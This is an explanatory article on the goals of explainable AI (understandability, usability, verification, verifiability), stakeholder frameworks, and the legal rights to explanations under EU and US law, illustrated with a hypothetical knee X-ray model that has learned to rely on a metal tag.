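# What explainable AI is for: understandability, usability, verification and verifiability

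## What do people want from explainable AI, and what do the four goals mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output or how the system works in general. The people who want explanations include those who build, deploy, use or regulate AI systems and those affected by the systems' decisions. Researchers call these people stakeholders, and call what they want from a system or its explanations desiderata (singular desideratum), or goals.

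Stakeholders want different things from explainable AI. A doctor wants to understand an explanation, a hospital wants the doctor to work well with the system, an engineer wants to establish whether the system does what it should, and a patient mostly wants to know whether one diagnosis is right. These goals are usually called understandability, usability, verification and verifiability, respectively. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, complain that researchers often expect explanations to satisfy every goal at once, and that the names of the goals mean different things in different disciplines.

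An invented case helps to distinguish the goals. A model estimates the probability of osteoarthritis from knee X-rays and scores well on test images. Technicians at one hospital, which treats many advanced cases, place a small metal tag at the edge of every image, and the model has learned to rely on the tag. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) note in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* that many classifiers treat irrelevant inputs as relevant. Lipton (2016) gives a real example in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. In the data, these patients died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less care.

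### Trained models, explanations and faithfulness

Unlike a conventional program, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote, a trained model gets its behavior from data. An optimization procedure adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. No line of code in the knee model mentions the tag. The tag's influence is spread across parameters that have no obvious individual meaning.

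Lipton describes three ways a person might understand a model. The person might work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time, or attach a plain meaning to each input and parameter. A mathematician might also prove that the training procedure will settle on a single solution. None of these applies to a large neural network, the usual choice for images.

Other models are readable in themselves, at least while they stay small. A short decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, is the standard example. A linear model is another. It computes its output as

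f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is an input (age, say, or weight), each w is the parameter for that input, and b is a constant. The contribution of input i is then just wᵢxᵢ. Even so, Lipton denies that any type of model is readable by nature, since a very deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The parameters can mislead, too. In a linear model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

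When nobody can read a model directly, researchers use post hoc explanations, which they produce after the fact. Two common methods, according to Langer and colleagues, are analyzing how outputs change with inputs and approximating the opaque model with a simpler one. A post hoc explanation may be local, meaning it concerns a single output, or global, meaning it concerns the model's overall behavior. A local explanation of the knee model's output for a patient from another hospital, whose image has no tag, might not reveal the fault. A global explanation might reveal it, but would be more complex and require more background knowledge from its reader.

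Feature attribution, the kind of post hoc explanation discussed most often below, scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. One simple method hides part of the input and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the knee model gives an image a probability of 0.90. When the engineer hides the tag and runs the model again, the probability falls to 0.35. When she hides only the joint, it falls to 0.85. The tag therefore gets a score of 0.55 and the joint a score of 0.05. Repeating this for every small patch of the image and coloring the patches by score produces a heatmap, also known as a saliency map. Unlike the output of the linear model above, a neural network's output does not split exactly into one contribution per input, because the effect of one patch can depend on what is in the others. Different attribution methods can therefore divide the same output differently.

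Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computed. A heatmap that highlighted the joint but not the tag would look medically sensible but would be false. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues regard faithfulness as essential in every use. Their 2025 paper on explanations under the European Union's AI Act, *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, calls an unfaithful explanation "useless at best, and possibly harmful."

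Researchers disagree about whether leaving things out makes an explanation unfaithful. Krutský and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness, so an explanation covering part of a model's behavior may count as unfaithful to the rest. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) instead holds that omitting calculation steps or secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but still faithful, as long as whatever it presents as decisive was decisive. This second position seems more workable, since any explanation short enough to read omits something. Under it, a heatmap could be faithful if it left out a faint influence from bone texture, but not if it left out the tag. The same paper also considers explanations that a generative model writes from documents, with no separate decision model behind them, in which case fidelity means fidelity to those documents.

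### How the list of goals grew

The goals predate current models. In the 1970s the developers of MYCIN, a medical consultation program built from hand-written rules, gave it a WHY command. A user could type it repeatedly to follow the chain of rules up to the program's top goal. The chain was an accurate record, but researchers found that users could not easily understand the reasoning from a paraphrase of it.

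Part of the trouble was that the record lacked the reasons behind the rules. In 1981, Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* distinguished describing what a program did from justifying why that was reasonable. Programmers need the knowledge behind a justification to write the program, but it does not appear in the code, so translating the code into English cannot recover it.

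Ten years later Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine characteristics of a good explanation component for expert systems, which are rule-based programs like MYCIN. The first was fidelity, for which they required the component to generate explanations from the same knowledge the system used to solve problems, because explanations a programmer had written in advance would go out of date as the system changed. Most of the other characteristics concerned the user. Explanations should follow normal patterns of conversation, take account of what the user already knows, and allow follow-up questions. In 1993 William Swartout and Johanna Moore listed five criteria: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency.

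That method of achieving fidelity relied on written-down knowledge, which trained models don't have. As these models spread, researchers began to speak of "interpretability" without agreeing on what it meant. Lipton argued in 2016 that the word covers several distinct ideas. Some researchers wanted interpretability for trust, others to find causes, to know whether a model would work in new settings, to inform a human decision-maker, or to check that decisions were fair. In Lipton's account, these motives all reflect a mismatch between how developers train and score a model, which is on how well it predicts labels, and the wider set of things people care about when they use it. The knee model fits this account well because it got a good test score for a bad reason.

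In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that interpretability can help people judge whether a system meets other goals, such as fairness, reliability and usability. They also pointed out that research on fairness and privacy had flourished without interpretability once those fields had formal criteria.

The lists then grew quickly. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) names usability among the properties that affect trust in a model, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) includes confidence and interactivity. By 2019 there were so many overlapping schemes that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US defense research agency DARPA, called it unhelpful to list them by discipline. Langer and colleagues drew 29 goals from more than 100 publications.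 Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), proposed twelve properties of a good explanation. Other researchers extended these to seventeen, and Krutský and colleagues cut them to six. The vocabulary that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 has 51 entries.

The lists of goals grew longer, but the evidence behind them did not improve. In Langer and colleagues' table, thirteen publications connect explanations with usability and thirteen connect them with verification, but the table records no empirical test of either connection. Experiments on both have appeared since. The same team suspected that authors were using different words for the same goal and the same word for different goals. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) blamed the confusion over vocabulary on how many different communities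 use the word "explainable."

The distinction between an explanation people can follow and one that is true of the system has nevertheless lasted since the expert systems. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, puts the two into separate principles. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a list of requirements for systems that explain themselves, also separates them, and counts an explanation as good only if it is correct and measurably helps its readers understand.

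### What the four goals mean

The vocabulary of Zhang and colleagues is a convenient starting point because it includes all four goals. Langer and colleagues' list of 29 items includes usability and verification but not understandability or verifiability. They left out understandability because they treat understanding as how explanations serve every goal, rather than as a separate item.

| Goal | Definition, after Zhang and colleagues | What the definition is about |
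|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Lay users can understand the explanation | The explanation |
| Usability | People have a usable system | The system |
| Verification | People can evaluate whether the system does what it is supposed to do | A test of the system |
| Verifiability | People can compare the explanation with prior expert knowledge | The explanation |

The last column is meant to help readers avoid the mistake, described by Zhang and colleagues, of treating every goal as a property of explanations. A team that does this may try to fix a biased system by redesigning its explanation screen. Most of the entries, though, need more work before they can serve as definitions.

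Defining understandability in terms of "lay users" is too narrow. The radiologist who reads the knee model's heatmaps is an expert in medicine but may well be a layperson in machine learning. A better definition is how well an explanation lets its intended reader grasp the system or its output. For the knee model, that depends on whether the radiologist understands that a bright patch marks only the part of the image that changed the score. The patch is easy to mistake for the site of the disease.

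The entry for usability is circular. Software designers usually define usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with a system. By this definition, usability depends partly on whether the heatmap helps within the few minutes that the radiologist has for each patient. Even a perfectly clear heatmap may slow the work down. Langer and colleagues give the example of expert users who want to get a task done, for whom any unnecessary information could be a reason to reject the system.

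Of the four goals, verification has the definition that needs the least revision. It means establishing whether a system does what it is supposed to do, which in the example means the engineer can find the fault. The engineer has more time than the radiologist and can compare many images. A bright spot at the edge of one image may look like noise, but the same spot in two hundred images from the same hospital gives the engineer something to investigate. Heatmaps may therefore help the engineer even when they don't help the radiologist.

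That leaves the patient's question, whether anyone can tell if this diagnosis is right. It ought to fall under verifiability, but the definition in the table does not quite reach it. Authors use the word in three senses, often without saying which they mean:

- Verifiability of an answer is how far an explanation lets its reader determine whether one particular output is correct.
- Verifiability of an explanation is how far someone can determine whether the explanation itself is true of the system.
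- Agreement with expert knowledge, which some authors also call verifiability, means that people can compare the explanation with what experts already know.

The patient's question concerns the verifiability of an answer. Lipton was concerned with the verifiability of an explanation when he called it an open question how an explanation "could be proven correct and not merely appeasing." In the table, verifiability means agreement with expert knowledge, a definition Zhang and colleagues credit to an earlier preprint by Krutský and colleagues. Krutský and colleagues add that an explanation can be verifiable in this sense without being intuitive, since an expert may be able to check a technical statement that a layperson cannot follow.

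The knee model shows that an explanation can be right in one sense and wrong in another. A heatmap that falsely highlights the joint fits what a radiologist knows about arthritis but misrepresents the model. If the heatmap instead highlights the tag, it conflicts with medical knowledge but describes the model accurately, as an engineer can confirm by hiding the tag. The accurate heatmap gives the radiologist a reason to set the model's answer aside, but someone still has to examine the knee, because a patient whose score came from the tag may have arthritis.

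### Knowing whether a system is fair, and having a fair system

Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways of satisfying any of the goals on these lists. Substantial satisfaction means that the system has the property people want. Epistemic satisfaction means that people can tell whether, and how far, it does.

Fairness illustrates the difference. Suppose that a bank's model marks down loan applicants from one ethnic group, and a faithful explanation reveals this. The regulator can now tell that the model is unfair, which satisfies the epistemic side, but the applicants will keep losing loans until the bank changes the model, its training data or how it uses the scores. To tell whether a model is unfair, the regulator must also decide what counts as unfair. Zhang and colleagues report that some formal definitions of fairness contradict one another, so no system can satisfy them all, and an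 explanation cannot settle which one to use.

An explanation can sometimes provide both kinds of satisfaction. In Langer and colleagues' account, a person who understands a recommendation better can also decide more independently of it, so the explanation both reveals and increases the user's autonomy. Usability falls between autonomy and fairness, because extra information can make a system easier to use, but a badly designed system may need rebuilding. With trust, an explanation can even increase one kind of satisfaction while reducing the other, because a user who learns where a system fails can better judge how far to trust it, and may well trust it less.

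Langer and colleagues conclude that explanations can contribute to the epistemic side of every desideratum (being able to tell whether it is met), but not always to the substantial side (meeting it). Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it holds only where the explanation is faithful and the reader understands it. Among the four goals, verification and verifiability both concern being able to tell whether something is correct, so explanations might serve them directly. Usability requires more than knowledge, because the system has to work well when someone uses it. In the knee model example, the engineer who finds the tag learns why the test scores were too good, but the model will keep using the tag until someone removes it from the images and retrains the model.

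## Who needs an explanation, for what purpose, and what does the law promise them?

The engineer in the knee example can act on what she finds by retraining the model, but the radiologist and the patient cannot, so they need something else from an explanation. Researchers have tried to work out who has a stake in an AI system and what each person needs, mostly by argument and sometimes by asking the people involved. European and American law already entitles some of these people to an explanation.

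### Five classes of stakeholder

Langer and colleagues follow *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* in distinguishing five classes of stakeholders. Users, such as doctors, loan officers and judges, take a system's outputs into account when they make decisions. Developers design and build the system. Affected parties, such as patients, job applicants and defendants, face the consequences of the decisions. Deployers, such as a hospital manager who buys a diagnostic model, decide where to use a system. Regulators set the legal and ethical rules, and Langer and colleagues include ethicists, lawyers and politicians in this class. One person can belong to several classes.

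The team identifies two important goals for each class. Users want usability and want to know how far to trust the system. Developers want verification and better performance. Affected parties care about fairness and about whether the system respects moral principles. Deployers want legal compliance and acceptance, because the worst outcome for them is a system that works well but that their staff refuse to use. Regulators want trustworthy systems and accountability, so that they can tell who is to blame when something goes wrong.

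These ten come from the team's table of 29 goals found in the literature. Apart from security, which the table lists for every group, users have thirteen goals, developers and regulators eight each, deployers four and affected parties three. The three for affected parties are fairness, morality and informed consent, all of which regulators share. No entry covers the patient's wish to know whether her own diagnosis is right.

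When a publication did not say who held a goal, the team assigned it themselves, and they call these assignments "mostly common-sense." A few look odd. They assigned privacy to users, although a diagnostic model mainly handles patients' data. They also assigned verification only to developers, but the hospital manager who buys the knee model has at least as much reason to check whether it works.

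The table also lists which publications tested their claims. It records no tests for usability or verification. Sixty-seven publications connect trust, the most popular goal, with explanations without testing the connection, and eleven report tests. Two of these found an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Langer and colleagues call for research on whether these goals matter to the people who supposedly hold them. The table is a good guide to what researchers believed in 2021, but it is weak evidence of what users or patients want.

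Wanting an explanation also does not always justify getting one. Langer and colleagues mention a job applicant who asks why they scored low on a selection test. A full answer could help people game the test, which would make it useless.

### Sorting people by what they mean by "why?"

Preece and colleagues had earlier divided the field into four communities: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Suppose someone from each community asks why the knee model gave an image a probability of 0.90. The developer wants to know whether there is a bug to fix. The theorist, who studies neural networks for their own sake, wants to know how such a network comes to respond to the edge of an image. The ethicist asks whether patients from other hospitals get worse care as a result. The user wants to know whether to act on the number, and perhaps how to justify acting on it. A heatmap with a bright patch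 at the edge might satisfy the developer but leave the other three with most of their questions unanswered.

Preece and colleagues use software engineering's distinction between verification (whether the team built the system right) and validation (whether it built the right system). They expect developers and theorists to care more about verification, and users and ethicists to care more about validation, though they admit they may be overgeneralizing.

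Members of the first three communities write most of the literature on explainable AI, and users generally write none of it. This helps explain the state of Langer and colleagues' table, since the class with the most goals has said the least about its own goals.

The scheme's weakness is its broad definition of a user. Preece and colleagues describe an insurance company that uses an AI tool to decide whether to sell someone a policy, and at what price. They count the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the client as users, even though the employee wants to get through the day's applications, the director wants profitable policies, and the client wants to know whether the price is right. The five-class scheme suits the four goals better because it classes the employee as a user, the director as a deployer and the client as an affected party.

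### Sorting people by what they know

Both schemes assume that designers can infer what a person needs from their role. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that roles conflate what someone knows with what they are trying to do. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of the same output and still need different explanations, because only the doctor studied medicine. An auditor without a developer's training may want the detailed view of individual inputs that other schemes reserve for developers. People's needs also change with experience, so a radiologist who has worked with a model for a year has different questions from one who has just started.

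Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. It divides knowledge into three types: formal knowledge, which textbooks teach; instrumental knowledge, which is skill with tools; and personal knowledge, which comes from experience. A person can have each type in three contexts: machine learning, the subject that the data are about, and the wider social and physical setting. Most people have several of these nine combinations to some degree.

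The knee model shows why this could matter. The technicians who place the metal tag on each image don't build the model, buy it, regulate it or make decisions with it, so a list of roles could leave them out. They may know nothing about machine learning, but they have instrumental knowledge of how their hospital makes X-rays. If someone showed them the heatmap, they would immediately recognize the bright patch as the tag. The engineer might need two hundred images to suspect the patch, and would still have to ask somebody what it was.

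Suresh and colleagues divide people's needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives that serve those goals, and immediate tasks. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021), a paper about applying explainable AI in practice, gives understanding how an input influences the output as an example of a task, debugging a model or complying with a rule as an objective, and trust as a goal. Two people with the same goal can need different tasks to reach it. A patient and an auditor may both want to know whether they can trust the knee model, but the patient will look at one image and the auditor at thousands.

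Suresh and colleagues applied the framework to 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users and report that it described all of them consistently. This is evidence that the vocabulary is rich enough, but not that designers who use it produce better explanations. Nine kinds of knowledge and three levels of need also make 27 combinations, which is a lot for a hospital's software team to work through.

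A simpler approach is to ask people, though the wording matters. Some researchers discussed in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* doubt that data scientists can usefully discuss explanation methods with stakeholders, since few radiologists, for example, have an opinion on feature attribution. They recommend asking stakeholders what they want to achieve. Other researchers treat an explanation as an answer to a question and give people a list of questions to choose from.

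### What people said, and what companies did

In a 2020 study, Andrea Brennen interviewed 60 stakeholders about what they wanted from explainable AI and found that they lacked a consistent vocabulary and had several separate uses in mind, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. In another 2020 study, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at organizations that used machine learning. According to a summary by Suresh and colleagues, many organizations said they wanted to give users insight into their systems, but only their own developers used the explanations.

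A plausible reason for this gap is that, according to Suresh and colleagues, researchers often do not say whom a method is for, and such methods tend to be most understandable to the people who build them. When researchers do aim at "laypeople," they may produce simpler pictures, but experiments have too often found these of little use in practice.

Both studies predate the spread of chatbots. Explanations no longer generally stay inside the company, because chatbots will explain an answer to anyone who asks. For models that score or classify people, explanations may well still stay inside. A bank's customers do not see the heatmaps or attribution scores that the bank's engineers use, and they have little means of requesting them except through the law.

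### From legal roles to the qualities of an explanation

Krutský and colleagues start from the EU's AI Act, a product-safety regulation that entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. To help people choose an explanation method for such systems, the researchers connect four roles with purposes, and each purpose with the qualities an explanation needs to serve it. Every purpose requires faithfulness, so the table leaves it out.

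| Role | Main purpose of an explanation | Qualities to look for, besides faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, who develops the model | Improve the model | Actionability, scalability |
| Deployer, who chooses it and sets it up | Check decisions against the deployer's own expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| Auditor, who evaluates it | Check compliance with regulation | Verifiability, scalability |
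| Subject, who lives with the outcome | Understand how to change the decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |

An actionable explanation suggests what someone could do to change the model or its output. A scalable explanation is practical to compute even for large models. A robust explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. Intuitiveness here means understandability to lay users, and verifiability means agreement with expert knowledge. Usability is not one of the six qualities, perhaps because it is a property of the whole system rather than of the explanation.

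The qualities an explanation should have also depend on what the system does to people. Explanations of safety-critical systems should be robust and verifiable. Explanations of surveillance should be intuitive, so that the people being watched can understand them. If a system decides on access to something like a job, a loan or a visa, its explanations should be verifiable and actionable. If a system influences behavior, it is most important that its explanations are actionable.

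The team's example is software that watches students through a camera during an exam and estimates whether they are cheating. The AI Act lists this use under education, but its main effect is surveillance, so the first quality to look for is intuitiveness. A school considering the software has the role of deployer. Early on, it wants to compare the software's decisions with what its teachers know about spotting cheats, so it also needs to look for robustness and verifiability. Faithfulness is the fourth quality it needs.

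The school's options depend on the model. If the software uses a single neural network to judge directly from the video whether a student is cheating, the school may have to settle for heatmaps, and should pick the most robust method among the faithful ones. If nobody has chosen the model yet, the team suggests one that first extracts facial features and then uses them to judge whether the student is cheating. The second step suits counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, a student could learn that the software would not have flagged her if she had looked away from the screen for five seconds instead of twelve.

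As a subject, the student is supposed to want an intuitive and actionable explanation, and the counterfactual is both. It would help her avoid another flag, and it would equally help a student who wanted to cheat without getting caught, which is the same worry Langer and colleagues have about selection tests. But if she was only looking at the clock, she wants to show that the software was wrong about her, and for that she needs the moment in the video that triggered the flag. Krutský and colleagues allow a role to have more than one purpose, so she could borrow the deployer's and check the decision against her own knowledge, since she knows best what she was looking at. Still, the main purpose their framework gives subjects is changing a decision rather than contesting it.

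The team argued for these links but did not test them with schools or students. The links are most useful as a reminder to decide whom a method is for before choosing it.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts with people who want to contest a decision. It gives people the right to challenge certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved." For years it was unclear what that phrase required, but the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

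The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract for 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that this was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting." In 2019 an Austrian court found this information insufficient, but the company added nothing, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court.

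That court noticed that the information CK had received suggested her credit standing was very good, while the assessment the operator had used rated her a bad risk for a contract at 10 euros a month. This was worse than vagueness, because the explanation she received was understandable but apparently did not describe the calculation that led the operator to refuse her the contract.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK should get the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. With the formula and enough scores, a competent person could test whether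 the formula had produced those scores. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure, and pointed out that companies could give out false information if nobody could check it.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The company must therefore explain the assessment that the operator used, and why its result differed from the one the company had given CK.

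The explanation must also be concise, in plain language and easy to obtain. The Court concluded that a company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is "sufficiently concise and intelligible." This part of the ruling serves understandability. It also means that a company cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its calculations are complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used that data.

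As one way of meeting the standard, the Court suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose that a company adds up points for various facts about a person, that each year at the current address is worth 10 points, and that the phone operator requires 500. An applicant with 470 points would need

(500 − 470) / 10 = 3

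more years at the same address. She can use this information without ever seeing the formula. If the company also tells her that it has her down as having moved in last year, and she has lived there for six, she has found an error that explains the refusal. In that sense the ruling serves the verifiability of an answer, and this was its purpose. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision before they understand the reasons for it. The help is limited, though. If the data are correct, the counterfactual gives her no way to tell whether years at an address say anything about who pays their phone bill.

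The Court was less generous about verifiability. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for CK to check its accuracy herself. The Court repeated that the company must explain what it actually did, but it did not adopt the expert's list. CK can check her personal data under the general right of access, but the Court does not require that everyone receive the list of scores, which would have let her test the explanation itself.

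Part of the reason is that such material may contain other people's data or trade secrets. The Court requires a company that claims this protection to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a trade secret is therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The applicant may have to rely on the judgment of an official who can inspect the secret material, which raises the problem of how an outsider can check a provider they distrust.

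The ruling does little for usability or verification. It does not concern whether the phone operator's staff can work well with the scores. An explanation of one person's score also cannot establish whether the scoring system does what it should for everyone else, so verification remains a task for authorities with wider access. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need to verify a system.

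### What the AI Act adds

The right in the GDPR applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a radiologist reads the knee model's output and then makes her own diagnosis, the patient probably cannot invoke this right. The AI Act covers many cases in which a person makes the final decision, and three of its articles deal with explanation.

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. The aim is usability, with understandability as a means to it. The intended reader is an organisation such as a hospital or a bank, so a technical explanation could be enough.

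Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. To decide when to override a system, they need a way to tell when it is wrong, so the article depends on being able to verify individual answers, though it does not prescribe how. Even a clear explanation works against the purpose of Article 14 if it makes the radiologist more confident in the knee model without helping her catch its mistakes.

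Under Article 86, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has a significant adverse effect on them. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This serves understandability and helps the person judge whether the decision was right. It need not involve any methods from explainable AI research. A bank could perhaps comply by saying that a model scored the application, that a loan officer reviewed the score, and that high existing debts were decisive. Krutský and colleagues note that scholars dispute whether the Act requires explainable AI methods at all. The right also exempts critical infrastructure and applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

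Article 86 is also limited to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. Diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, because it is a medical device. The knee patient whose arthritis score came from a metal tag would probably have no right to an explanation under either law, as long as a doctor made the diagnosis.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces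 New Rules*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for Annex III would have started.

The amendment does not change Article 86, which is in another chapter of the Act and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether a rejected loan applicant could successfully rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

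Many applicants may have to wait even longer. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by the new start date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this limit also covers Article 86. A bank that buys a scoring model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act, although it could still owe one under the GDPR. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

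The same amendment gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, exclusive responsibility for certain systems, including many of those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. In supervising them, the Office may order companies to provide access to their systems and "explanations relating to" them. It may also appoint independent experts and fine companies that supply incorrect information. Of all these provisions, the power to order both access and explanations comes closest to serving verification, because an official can compare the explanation with what the system does.

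### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long had a narrower one for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, so lenders cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the result.

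The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, much as the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure actually applied. But the commentary requires far less detail than the Court did. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence." The applicant in the earlier example would learn that her length of residence contributed to the refusal, but not that she was three years short or that the company believed she had moved in last year.

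## What makes an explanation understandable, and how is understanding measured?

A credit applicant who is told she was refused because of "length of residence" understands the wording but almost nothing about the system. Ease of reading is a property of the text or picture, while understanding is a state of the reader and depends partly on what she already knows. Writers can make an explanation easier to read without meeting a reader, so it is tempting to substitute ease of reading for understanding.

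An explanation's fluency may be a poor guide to how well it helps a reader predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations of three small language models' answers to questions about a passage. An attribution method picked out the parts of the passage that had most influenced each answer. One kind of explanation put the most influential sentence into a fixed template. For another, a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a single fluent sentence. A separate AI model then used the explanation to predict how the original model would answer a different question about the same passage. The template raised the share of exactly right predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the fluent version raised it by about 2. People may benefit more from good prose than an AI reader does.

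### Mental models

A mental model is a person's picture of a system, which they use to predict what the system will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines this formally. A person sees an input x, the model's output and its explanation, and forms a mental model h. For any other input x′, h(x′) is the output the person expects, or blank if they cannot tell. A good explanation produces a mental model that is general, meaning that it covers inputs other than x, and precise, meaning that the outputs the person expects match the model's actual outputs.

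How many cases a mental model covers is separate from how accurate it is. A radiologist who sees a heatmap that highlights the joint may conclude that the knee model's score rises with joint damage. This mental model covers every X-ray, but it is wrong about those with a metal tag. If she learns only that a tag raises the score, she will be right about the tag but won't know what score to expect for X-rays from hospitals that don't use tags.

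### Understanding as a set of abilities

Nobody can inspect a reader's mental model directly, so Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose describing understanding through abilities. On their account, someone who understands an aspect of a system typically has certain abilities related to it, and the stronger those abilities are, the better they understand it. They found that research in philosophy, psychology, education, causal inference and human factors all describes understanding in terms of abilities, and they grouped these abilities into six clusters.

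| Ability | What the person can do | An example from the knee model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what a piece of information stands for | The radiologist knows that 0.90 is a probability of arthritis |
| Assessing | Judge when an output, or another aspect of the system, is inadequate | She sees that a score resting on a metal tag is unsound |
| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | She expects a lower score once the tag is gone |
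| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | The engineer removes the tags and retrains the model |
| Explaining | Describe what caused an output or how the parts work together | The engineer tells the hospital how the tag affected its scores |
| Designing | Specify a whole system that meets given requirements | A developer builds a readable model that ignores the edge of the image |

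Abilities further down the table tend to be more demanding, except that Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is loose, so an engineer may be able to explain how the model reached a score without knowing enough medicine to assess whether the score was appropriate.

Not everyone needs the most demanding abilities. The team's running example is software that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess what led to her rejection. An auditor also needs to predict whether the software will stay fair, and a developer who has to repair it needs to intervene. The account is useful in practice because it replaces a vague requirement, such as "users should understand the system," with the specific abilities those users need, which can then be tested.

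Philosophers have objected that abilities are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A person might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. Another might repeat an explanation without understanding it, or predict correctly by luck when a system has only a few possible outputs. Speith and colleagues reply that researchers can detect rote repetition and lucky guesses with careful tests, by asking people to reformulate the explanation or to predict the outputs for a range of changed cases. They admit that even a good test may not satisfy a demanding philosophical account of understanding, and claim only that abilities are the most useful stand-in for it.

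Krishnan raised a more radical objection in 2020, arguing that researchers should stop trying to define such terms and work directly on goals like fairness. This has some force when a goal can be measured directly, since a regulator can compare a bank's refusal rates without understanding its model, but less when someone has to decide what to do about a single output. Speith and colleagues add that the same gaps in understanding recur across many goals, so they are worth studying separately.

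### Counting parts and asking readers

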